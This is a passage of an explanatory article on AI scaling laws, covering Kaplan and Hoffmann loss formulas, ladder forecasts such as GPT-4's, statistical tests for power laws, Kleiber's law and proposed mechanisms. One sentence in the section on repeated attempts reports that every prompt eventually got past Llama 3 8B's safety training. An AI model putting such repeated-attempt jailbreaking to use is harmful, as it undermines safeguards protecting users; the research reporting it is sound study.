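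| Line | Experiment | Range covered |
|---|---|---|
| L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Models of many sizes, trained on all the text until they nearly stopped improving | six orders of magnitude |
| L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | One 36-layer model, trained on portions of the text until its loss on test text stopped falling | more than two |
| L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | The lowest loss that any model reached with each amount of compute | eight |

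In the last row, C is in PF-days and is corrected for batch size. Most of the runs used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens, which wastes compute at some stages of training, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small enough batch. Without the correction, the exponent is 0.057. They advised using the corrected line for predictions. Over four orders of magnitude of compute, the difference in slope changes the forecast by about 6%. They also left single-layer networks out of the fit, because the frontier has a lump where two-layer networks start to outperform them.

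A forecast from one number, such as N, works only if the other features of a model matter little. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by changing the shape of their networks while holding N fixed. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. The line is so shallow that lowering the loss by 3% takes nearly 50% more parameters, but a 3% difference is still small compared with the effect of a million-fold change in size. The models' losses on books and Wikipedia, which were not part of their training text, also fell along lines with nearly the same exponent.

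To make a forecast, one puts a compute budget into the formula. At 1 PF-day,

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 1)^0.050 ≈ 2.66 nats

and at 10,000 PF-days,

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 10,000)^0.050 ≈ 1.68 nats

The second budget is 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP, several orders of magnitude more than any of their runs used. They expected the line to fail at or before roughly that point, where it crosses their line for data.

The group checked the compute line against a separate formula they had fitted for how the loss depends on model size and the number of training steps. They used this formula to work out the best use of a compute budget and got an exponent of about 0.054, close to the 0.050 they measured directly. Because the two results share much of the same data, their agreement shows that the fits were consistent with each other, but not that either would hold for larger models.

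### The ladder procedure

Based on these results, developers routinely train a series of small models, often called a ladder, and use it to predict how a larger model will perform before they train it.

1. Fix the recipe. This includes the network design, the mixture of training text, the vocabulary, and rules for how settings such as the learning rate change with size.
2. Train the ladder. The sizes should be spread evenly along a logarithmic axis, so each model is larger than the last by about the same factor.
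3. Measure every model's loss on the same text, which none of them saw in training.
4. Fit a curve to the losses, usually a power law with a floor.
5. Extend the curve to the planned model and write down the prediction before the result is available.
6. Train the large model and compare. This held-out run tests the forecast because it played no part in the fit.

The first step is difficult because developers normally lower the learning rate during a run, on a schedule set in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models did clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. The loss measured halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run half as long with a schedule to match. To avoid this problem, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size of model with several schedule lengths. They think the problem partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues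 recommended larger models than Hoffmann and colleagues did.

The fourth step also involves choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that the equation, training setup and fitting method vary between studies. Any of these can change the fitted law and the conclusion drawn from it. According to Li and colleagues, researchers often also use small runs to choose a large model's architecture and settings, so an error in the fit can affect the model itself as well as the forecast of its loss.

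### The Hoffmann formula and its frontier

Kaplan's compute line gives the loss for a budget that someone has already divided well between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that covers any division:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The logarithm of the right-hand side is the log-sum-exp function of the previous section, and Hoffmann and colleagues did the fitting in that form.

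They compared predicted and measured losses on a logarithmic scale, using a measure of error that gives little weight to outliers. When they gave outliers more weight, the formula fitted the low-compute runs too closely and poorly predicted larger runs that had been left out of the fit.

The compute-optimal frontier follows from the formula and the rule C ≈ 6ND. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes the model 1% larger. The parameter term falls by about α percent of its value. The amount of data must shrink by 1% to pay for this, so the data term rises by about β percent of its value. At the best division, the gain and the loss cancel:

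α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues had derived the same condition for their own formula in 2019. With Hoffmann's exponents, this condition makes the data term 0.34/0.28, or about 1.21, times as large as the parameter term at every point on the frontier, so the two terms shrink by the same proportion.

To divide both terms by a factor r, N must grow by r^(1/α) and D by r^(1/β). Compute is proportional to their product, so it must grow by r^(1/α + 1/β). Turning this around, multiplying compute by some factor c divides both terms by c raised to the power 1/(1/α + 1/β), which simplifies to αβ/(α + β). Since the reducible loss is the sum of the two terms,

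L(C) − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The reducible loss on the frontier is therefore a pure power law, with an exponent of −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.154. The slope is shallower than the slope for parameters or data alone, because each increase in compute is split between the two. Halving the reducible loss takes about 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as many tokens, or about 91 times as much compute.

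Putting in the constants gives

L(C) ≈ 1.69 + 1,071·C^(−0.1535), with C in FLOP

At 1 PF-day this formula gives a loss of about 2.62, close to Kaplan's 2.66. At 10,000 PF-days it gives 1.92, while Kaplan's line gives 1.68, slightly below Hoffmann's floor. The two groups used different text and vocabularies, so the losses are not strictly comparable and the agreement at 1 PF-day is partly luck. But only Hoffmann's formula has a floor, so it should give the higher loss when compute is large, as it does at 10,000 PF-days.

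### Forecasts that developers checked

The best-known forecast from a ladder is for GPT-4, a language model released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = a·C^b + c, a power law with a floor, to the losses of much smaller models trained in the same way. OpenAI measured the losses on its internal computer code, which was not part of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from that run.

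OpenAI reports that the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but gives no figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size and compute, citing competition and safety, and its plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can see from the plot that the point lies close to the curve, but they can't check the fit. How far the curve was extrapolated is also slightly unclear. In the passage on loss, OpenAI writes that the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute", but the introduction to the same section gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 times less. Either way, the forecast covered at least three orders of magnitude, much further than Rosenfeld and colleagues had gone.

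A training run as large as GPT-4's was too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI built training software whose results would change predictably with scale. The forecast of GPT-4's loss therefore tested that software as much as the power law. OpenAI also used small models to forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, which is a different problem from forecasting loss.

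A more recent example gives full numbers over a shorter range. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained networks that work entirely in images. Each network receives a question as text printed in a picture, then draws its working and its answer in a sequence of new pictures. Chu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, five times each from different random starting points. They measured the share of steps in which the network drew something wrong, which is an error rate rather than a loss, and fitted a power law without a floor.

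The fit used the four sizes up to 130 million parameters. On text problems, such as multiplication and factual questions, the exponent was −0.360. The 458-million-parameter model's error on these problems was 0.037, 2% below the prediction. On a task of tracing tangled curves, the exponent was −0.340 and the error was 8% above the prediction.

The 2% result probably makes the line look more precise than it is. The error on text problems was 0.174 for the smallest model and 0.064 at 130 million parameters. A line through those two points has a slope of −0.352 and predicts 0.041 for the largest model, about 11% too high. Including the sizes in between lowered the fitted line, this time to nearly the right place. With this much scatter, a miss of 8% is as normal as one of 2%.

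| Forecast | Quantity | How far beyond the fitted runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, ImageNet | Classification error | up to 16 times the parameters and 8 times the data | 4.5% on average, standard deviation 4.7% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-103 | Loss | the same | 0.5% on average, standard deviation 1.7% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Loss on computer code | 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute | no figure published |
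| Chu and colleagues, text problems | Wrong steps | 3.5 times the parameters | measured value 2% below forecast |
| Chu and colleagues, curve tracing | Wrong steps | 3.5 times the parameters | measured value 8% above forecast |

The robotics forecasts by Zholus and colleagues, also from 2026, extended to at most four times the size of the largest fitted model, a range similar to that of Chu and colleagues. The tests published with full numbers therefore cover only modest extrapolations, and the longest extrapolation was reported in the least detail. The percentages are also hard to compare across rows. A language model's loss includes a floor that almost every forecast gets roughly right, so a 2% error in the total loss can mean a much larger error in the reducible part, which is the loss above the floor. If the loss is 1.92 and the floor is 1.69, 2% of the total is about 17% of the reducible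 loss.

### How forecasts changed spending

Forecasts first helped developers seek funding. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes such precise prediction as unusual in the history of software and a powerful tool for driving investment, because a team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that it will produce something valuable. The lines support only part of that confidence, since they predict the model's loss and not what customers will pay for it.

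A developer can use the frontier formula to predict how far extra compute would lower a model's loss. Gopher, a language model from Google's DeepMind with 280 billion parameters, took about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Hoffmann's frontier gives a loss of about 1.93 nats for that much compute and 1.86 nats for ten times as much, an improvement of about 0.07 nats. The developer can use that estimate to decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

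The lines also changed how developers divided compute between larger models and longer training. Researchers had usually trained a model until it almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model with 2.7 times as many parameters could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped when its loss was still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach, instead of training the smaller model to within 2% of its final value. For each tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and using only about twice as much data.

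Several developers similarly put most of their extra compute into larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, 530 billion. All three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann's formula shows what was wrong with that plan for Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the parameter term about 0.05 nats and the data term about 0.25. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would have had a loss only about 0.05 lower. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a total loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

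Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a varied collection of test documents, and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on a broad exam-style test. With a quarter of the parameters, it also needed less memory and computation for each answer. The comparison tested how to divide computation between model size and training data more than it tested a predicted loss. It was also imperfect, because Chinchilla used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which accounts for some of its advantage. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that they had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales.

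Developers rely on such forecasts because they can usually train a model of this size only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues note. They add that the number of chips and the time available often fix the compute budget in advance. The choice of size does not have to be exact. By Kaplan's estimate, a model with anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best number of parameters needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

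Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of large models relied heavily on scaling laws for crucial training decisions. The lines for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict its training data. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, notes that this second stage again changes how models scale. A line fitted to pretraining losses can help developers set the budget for pretraining, but they need separate measurements for reinforcement learning.

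## How can a real power law be told from a curve that only looks straight?

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, including on log-log axes. If a curve's local slope changes by c per decade, and a straight line joins two of its points w decades apart, the gap between the line and the curve is widest about halfway, at c·w²/8 decades.

With c = 0.1, the gap is about 3% of y over one decade, 12% over two and 58% over four. Halving the range divides the gap by four. If the measurements had 5% scatter, this bend would therefore be visible over two decades but probably not over one.

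### Why a high R² is weak evidence

People often support a claimed power law by quoting R², the share of the variation in log y that the fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that the line passes through every point. For many evenly spaced points on a curve whose slope changes steadily by a total of Δs around an average of s, with no measurement error,

R² = 1 / (1 + (Δs/s)²/60)

If the slope triples from −0.5 to −1.5 across the plot, the change in slope (Δs) equals the average steepness (s), and a straight-line fit still has an R² of 60/61, or about 0.98. R² compares the line's errors with the total variation in the data, so a curve that falls a long way can be far from the line and still give an R² close to 1.

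A straight line can fit a curve with a high R² even when the curve only looks straight. The line fitted to the first four points of the invented loss curve in the section on bends has an R² of 0.988, but it drops below the curve's floor of 2 when extended far enough.

### A relation between two quantities is not a distribution

Researchers use the term "power law" for two kinds of claim that need different tests. The first is about how two quantities are related, such as an animal's mass and its metabolic rate, or a model's compute and its loss. Each point on the plot is then a pair of measurements. The second is about the distribution of a single quantity, such as city population, and the vertical axis shows how common each size is. In a power-law distribution, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some minimum x_min.

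AI scaling laws are relations between variables, so fitting a line to log y against log x is a reasonable way to estimate their exponents, as long as a straight line is the right shape. The same method can give badly wrong estimates for a distribution, because the largest values are rare and their frequencies are very noisy.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, demonstrated this with 10,000 artificial values from a distribution with α = 2.5. They counted the values in bins of equal width and fitted a line to the logarithms of the counts, which gave α = 1.39. Bins that widened with x gave 1.19. The stated uncertainties were only 0.05 and 0.02, so nothing warned the user that the answers were wrong. The method they recommend needs no bins:

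α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the exponent that makes the n observed values most probable. It gave 2.50.

### Testing a claimed distribution

An estimate of α assumes that the power law is correct. To test the assumption, Clauset and colleagues use a three-step procedure.

1. Estimate x_min and α. For each possible x_min, fit a power law to the values above it and find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit. Statisticians call this gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Keep the x_min that gives the smallest one.
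2. Test the fit. Generate a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each, and measure the distance again. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data do from theirs. A p-value of 0.1 or less rules out the power law.
3. Compare rivals. Calculate how probable the data are under the power law and under other distributions, such as a log-normal or an exponential. A further test shows whether the difference is too large to be chance.

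The third step is necessary because a small sample from another distribution can pass the second. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes, and on average the test could not reject a power law for any of them. It rejected a power law for the log-normal and exponential data only when the samples were larger.

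They then applied the procedure to 24 real data sets that other people had suggested follow power laws. Seven failed the second step, including the sizes of forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The comparison with other distributions weakened the case for many of the other 17. Clauset (2009) lists the final verdicts in *Power laws and all that jazz, redux*.

| Support for a power law | Data sets | Examples |
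|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: it fits, but so do other distributions | 10 | populations of US cities, citations of scientific papers, deaths in wars |
| Only with a cut-off that makes the largest values rarer | 10 | earthquakes, solar flares, forest fires |
| None | 3 | wealth, sizes of web downloads, links in a bacterium's metabolic network |

The power-law fit to the solar flare data had a p-value of 1.00, the best possible, but a power law with a cut-off fit clearly better. The tests ruled out a log-normal for only one of the 24 data sets, the web downloads, where the power law failed too. Even for word frequencies, the direct comparison between a power law and a log-normal was inconclusive.

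Of the 24 data sets in the study, 17 passed the basic test, and 11 had moderate or good support as pure power laws. Stumpf and Porter's 2012 claim that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical testing is too strong for these results. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that only three of the data sets had less than moderate support, but it counts the ten cases with a cut-off as successes.

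The procedure does not apply directly to a loss curve, which does not plot a probability distribution. The same order of steps still works, though. We first check that a power law fits the data well, then test whether it fits better than other plausible curves. Clauset and colleagues also explain that this matters for forecasts because two curves that no test can tell apart within the data may differ enormously beyond it.

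### How many decades are enough?

Stumpf and Porter suggested as a rule of thumb that a candidate power law, whether a relation or a distribution, should look roughly straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes.

Many published claims cover a narrower range. *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, by Avnir, Biham and colleagues, surveyed all 96 experimental reports of fractals in the *Physical Review* journals from 1990 to 1996. Fractals are shapes that look similar at every magnification, and an ideal fractal follows a power law over an unlimited range of scales. The reported power laws typically spanned about 1.3 decades, a factor of 20, and most spanned between 0.5 and 2 decades.

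A power law in a physical object can hold only at scales between the size of its atoms or particles and the size of the whole object. Avnir and colleagues still think short power laws can be useful, because they condense a complicated shape into one or two numbers. In a later exchange with Mandelbrot, the mathematician who made fractals famous, they pointed out that his best-known example, the length of Britain's coast, had the same weakness, because the coastline measurements behind it also spanned about 1.3 decades on average.

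AI scaling laws meet the two-decade rule on the horizontal axis but not on the vertical one. At α = 0.05, eight decades of compute reduce the loss by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Reducing the loss by two decades would take forty decades of compute. The line that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters covers a factor of about 2.9 in loss over six decades, and a line with their exponent for data covers a factor of about 1.5 over two decades of data.

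A small vertical range is less of a problem when the measurements are precise. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training the same model from a different random start changes the loss by roughly 0.02 nats, which is 0.7% of a loss of 3. In a separate experiment with a small model, they estimate the variation at about 0.05 nats, or 1.7%. Both amounts are small compared with a 2.5-fold fall in loss. Whether they are small enough to identify a power law depends on how closely another formula can match it over the same range.

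### A power law against a logarithm

A logarithmic curve is a plausible alternative to a power law because it also falls more and more slowly as x grows. For example, with the right choice of b, the curve y = 1 − b·log x matches the power law y = x^(−0.05) at both ends of the data.

From x = 1 to x = 100, the power law and the logarithm both fall from 1 to 0.794. At the midpoint on the log scale, x = 10, the power law gives 0.891 and the logarithm 0.897. This 0.7% difference is about the same as the variation between training runs, so a few data points could not show which curve is right. But well past the data, the logarithm is 7% below the power law at x = 10,000 and 24% below it at x = 1,000,000.

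Matching the curves over eight decades makes them much easier to tell apart.

| x | Power law, x^(−0.05) | Logarithm matched at x = 1 and x = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10² | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 10⁴ | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10⁸ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The difference at the midpoint is now 11%, many times the variation between runs. Fitting the logarithm to all the points, instead of only the two ends, would roughly halve the largest gap, but precise measurements would still show it. Four decades beyond the data, the power law gives 0.25 and the logarithm 0.10. The power law never reaches zero, but the logarithm does at about 10^13.3, which is impossible for a loss on unpredictable text.

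A long horizontal range can therefore make up for a shallow slope, at least when ruling out this alternative. The gap at the midpoint grows roughly with the square of the number of decades, so it is about sixteen times as large over eight decades as over two.

### What AI researchers have tested

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues plot a power law and a logarithm through the same points for loss against parameters. They judge that the power law fits better "at a qualitative level", but give no test statistic. Over six decades at α = 0.076, a logarithm that matches the power law at both ends would be about 14% too high in the middle, so a judgement by eye is credible here. Over two decades of data at α = 0.095, the gap would be only about 2%, and a judgement by eye would be much less credible.

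Kaplan and colleagues left out single-layer networks, as in their compute fit, and here they also left out the largest models, which had not finished training. They had a technical reason for both exclusions and report that including these models changes the constants only slightly. Still, a bend is easiest to see at the ends of the range, so any exclusion there deserves this kind of check.

Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law plus a floor with an exponential plus a floor, a + b·e^(−cx). Both formulas have three constants, so neither had the advantage of an extra one. In one experiment with two-layer networks on natural language, the exponential's mean squared error was about 53 times as large as the power law's for loss against data and 11 times as large for loss against parameters.

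They summarise the advantage as a factor of 50 to 100 for data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 for parameters. For data, the averages they list for individual experiments vary more widely, from about 6 to about 390. The power law fit better in every experiment, but the smallest factor came from four-layer networks trained on natural language, which are closer to real language models than most of the others and so matter most to developers.

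An exponential is also easy to rule out. It falls from 90% to 10% of its starting height above the floor while x grows only 22-fold, so it can't fit a loss that keeps improving over many factors of ten in x. Slower curves, such as a power law whose exponent changes with scale, remain possible. In the robotics study by Zholus and colleagues, that form predicted results for larger models better than a power law with a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues compared errors on the points they had fitted, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

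### Kleiber's law, a famous line that curves

One power law in biology looked secure for decades. In the 1930s, the physiologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's basal metabolic rate, the energy it uses at rest, is proportional to its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier should use only 1,000 times as much energy. *Laying down the law* (Smil, 2000) still described the rule as holding across 18 orders of magnitude, from microbes to whales.

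Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, notes that Kleiber's line rested on only 13 measurements. In collections of 391 and 619 species, Painter found that the slope increases with mass.

Kolokotrones and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2010, as *Scaling up the curvature of mammalian metabolism* (2014) explains. They added a squared term to the line for mammals:

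ln B = β₀ + β₁·ln M + β₂·(ln M)²

Here B is the metabolic rate, corrected for body temperature, and M is the mass. The local slope is β₁ + 2β₂·ln M, which rises with mass because β₂ is positive. This would explain a long dispute over the exponent. According to *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate among individual birds and mammals* (2013), studies of smaller mammals tended to find slopes close to 2/3, and studies of larger ones tended to find slopes close to 3/4. Each slope could be correct for the range of masses studied.

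When a line is extended from a 30-gram mouse to a 3.7-tonne elephant, a slope of 2/3 gives a metabolic rate for the elephant about 2.7 times lower than a slope of 3/4 does.

Data spanning many decades did not prevent this mistake. *Is allometric scaling a mathematical artefact* describes a collection of 626 species, ranging from a 2.4-gram shrew to a 3,672-kilogram elephant. Their masses span 6.2 decades and, at a slope of 3/4, their metabolic rates span about 4.6 decades, far more than the two-decade rule requires on either axis.

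A sum of two power laws also describes the bend. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2018) fits 637 mammals with

B = 0.0016·M + 0.079·M^(2/3)

The first term represents energy that the body converts to work, and the second represents the heat it gives off. This two-term formula fits as well as the squared formula but has one fewer constant, and it must curve upward because it adds power laws with different exponents. A single power law fitted to the same animals has an exponent of about 0.72. With M in grams, the two-term formula's local slope rises from about 0.68 for the shrew to 0.92 for the elephant. By the R² formula above, a bend of that size would lower R² by only about 0.002.

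The cause of the bend is still disputed. The 2013 study also found signs of it in the energy use of free-living mammals, but favours a different explanation, that aquatic mammals can sustain a higher metabolic rate because water carries heat away faster than air. If their points lie above the rest, the two groups together can look like one curve. Similarly, a bend in a loss curve can come from a change in how developers trained the larger models, so it is worth checking whether all the points belong to the same series.

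### A checklist for a straight line

Four checks are useful for any relation that looks straight on log-log axes, including a loss curve.

1. Plot the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted values of log y, against log x. They should scatter around zero without a pattern. In the invented example with a floor, the four points are 5% above the line, 5% below, 5% below and 5% above. This U shape shows that the curve is convex, even though R² is 0.988. An arch shows that it is concave.
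2. Compare local slopes. Fit the lower and upper halves of the data separately, then refit after dropping a few points from either end. The exponent should stay the same within its uncertainty. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their exponents depended on the fitting range in nearly all cases, and that ordinary confidence intervals did not include this uncertainty.
3. Fit rival forms. For a falling loss, these should include a logarithm, a power law with a floor, and a power law whose exponent changes with scale. A formula with more constants will usually fit better, so a small improvement from an extra constant proves little. If two forms fit equally well, calculate the forecast from each and report both.
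4. Predict held-out points. Leave the largest runs out, choose the formula without looking at them, and then compare. The runs have to be large enough for the rivals to disagree by more than the noise. After a fit over two decades at α = 0.05, the power law and the matched logarithm differ by about 2% at ten times the largest fitted compute, and by 7% at a hundred times. With 0.7% variation between runs, one held-out run at ten times the compute gives a useful hint, and one at a hundred times can settle the choice between these two.

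## Why should a straight line continue beyond the data?

People can justify extending a straight line beyond the data by how far it has already held or by a mechanism that explains it. If a line has stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude, where it had many chances to bend, that is some evidence that it will continue. But Kleiber's line for metabolic rate also seemed straight over a wide range, and it turned out to curve.

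An opinion poll's sampling error falls as the number of interviews to the power −1/2, because the errors of independent answers partly cancel. Knowing this mechanism, we can predict the exponent before taking any measurements. We can also predict where the line ends, because more interviews hardly help once the sampling error is smaller than the bias in the questions or in the choice of respondents. A good theory of AI scaling would let us predict both the exponent and where the line ends.

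### Power laws have no special scale

Doubling x changes a power law by the same percentage wherever one starts. Scientists call this property scale invariance. In symbols,

f(c·x) = g(c)·f(x)

for all positive c and x, where the factor g(c) depends only on c. Every power law has this property, with g(c) = c^k. No other continuous function with positive values does, as a short proof shows.

1. Set x = 1. Then f(c) = g(c)·f(1), so g is just f divided by a constant.
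2. Multiplying x by c and then by d must give the same result as multiplying it by c·d at once, so g(c·d) = g(c)·g(d).
3. Write G(u) for ln g(e^u). The product rule becomes a sum rule, G(u + v) = G(u) + G(v).
4. The sum rule gives G(2) = 2·G(1), G(1/2) = G(1)/2 and so on, so G(u) = k·u for every fraction u, with k = G(1). Because G is continuous, the same holds for all the numbers in between.
5. Undoing the logarithm gives g(c) = c^k, and therefore f(x) = f(1)·x^k.

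Any function other than a pure power law has at least one special scale. In the exponential e^(−x/τ), that scale is τ. In a power law with a floor, it is the point where the falling part equals the floor. With unlimited data, Hoffmann's formula reaches that point at about 10 million parameters.

A straight line means that no special scale has appeared in the measured range, but one may lie beyond it. For example, the curve x^(−0.05)·e^(−x/s) follows a power law at first but drops sharply once x reaches s. When x is a thousandth of s, the curve is 0.1% below the power law. Kaplan and colleagues' training runs varied by about 0.7%, so data with similar variation could span eight powers of ten in x, end at that point, and show no sign of the drop.

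### How exponential curves average to a power law

The best-understood mechanism applies to repeated attempts at a task rather than to training. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied language models that made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. Earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k.

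The power law was puzzling because no single problem follows one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for individual problems.

The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Suppose that for small p, the density of problems with success probability p is C·p^(b−1). If we use this density over the whole range, the average failure rate is

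F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp

When k is large, only problems with very small p still contribute, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

F(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) · ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The last integral is Γ(b), the gamma function of b, which does not depend on k. When F is small, the negative logarithm of the success rate, −log(1 − F), is almost equal to F, so it follows the same power law.

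For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the integral is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 100 attempts, the average failure rate is still about 1%, although the failure rate on a problem with p = 0.5 is about 10⁻³⁰. Nearly all the remaining failures are on problems with p of about 1/k or less. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves most of those problems and leaves a harder group about a tenth the size.

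Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent −b can occur only if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The line therefore continues only while there are ever-harder problems. Any real test has a hardest problem, and once k is well above 1/p for that problem, the failure rate falls exponentially. They saw this in data on repeated attempts to get past models' safety training. Every prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of attempts, and the model's curve fell faster than any power law. If a model can never solve some of the problems, the curve levels off instead.

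Schaeffer and colleagues used the mechanism to improve the forecast. They estimated the distribution of p from the attempts and calculated the exponent from that distribution, instead of fitting a line to the averages. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold or, equivalently, achieved the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

Two exponentials can also combine into a power law in training. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats learning as a search that has to cross barriers with exponentially distributed heights. If a barrier of height h takes time e^(sh) to cross, and a share e^(−λh) of barriers are higher than h, then the share that take longer than t to cross is t^(−λ/s), so the waiting times follow a power law.

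### Skills learned in order of frequency

No comparable proof exists for training loss, but researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. They assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th most frequently used skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

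If each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed, the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to the sum of the remaining shares:

(n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α

With α = 1, for example, a network that has learned 10 skills lacks the required skill in 5.8% of cases, and one that has learned 100 lacks it in 0.6%. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the network's total number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α).

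The model always predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. Suppose a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The n-th skill appears about D·n^(−(α+1)) times in D examples, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). But Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for parameters (0.076). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training steps, where the model usually gives too small an exponent.

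The mechanism works on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 separate puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly and at a different time, but the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted line.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Six Pythia models gave an exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest model into apparent skills and measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. However, the fit that gave 0.083 left out the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it nearly doubles the exponent, which would make the implied slope about −1.16. The measured slope is too uncertain to show which implied slope is right. Most predictions also improved at several model sizes instead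 of jumping once, so each would have to depend on many skills.

In this model, the line ends when the skills run out, possibly without warning. If there are only K skills, the reducible loss after the network has learned n of them is proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α). The second term is constant, so a fit includes it in the floor, which makes the predicted floor too low. The fitted curve would match every measurement until the network had learned the last skill, and then the loss would stop falling before it reached the predicted floor.

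### Covering the data more finely

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from the geometry of the data. A photograph with a million pixels could vary in a million ways, but real photographs vary in far fewer. The paper assumes that the data fill a smooth space with d dimensions, called a manifold, and that a large network handles new examples by interpolating between nearby training examples.

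If the data varies in d dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest training example takes 2^d times as much data. The distance therefore shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the amount of data. If the network is nearly linear between examples, its error grows as the square of the distance, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss falls as D^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling, and a similar argument applies to parameters. The data exponent of 0.28 in Hoffmann's formula would correspond to about 14 dimensions.

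On artificial data with a known number of dimensions d, the measured exponents were close to 4/d, but the relation was less clear for standard image collections. Merging image classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed them a lot. Both results are consistent with the inputs determining the exponent. The theory is harder to apply to text, because a sequence of separate tokens doesn't obviously lie in a smooth space.

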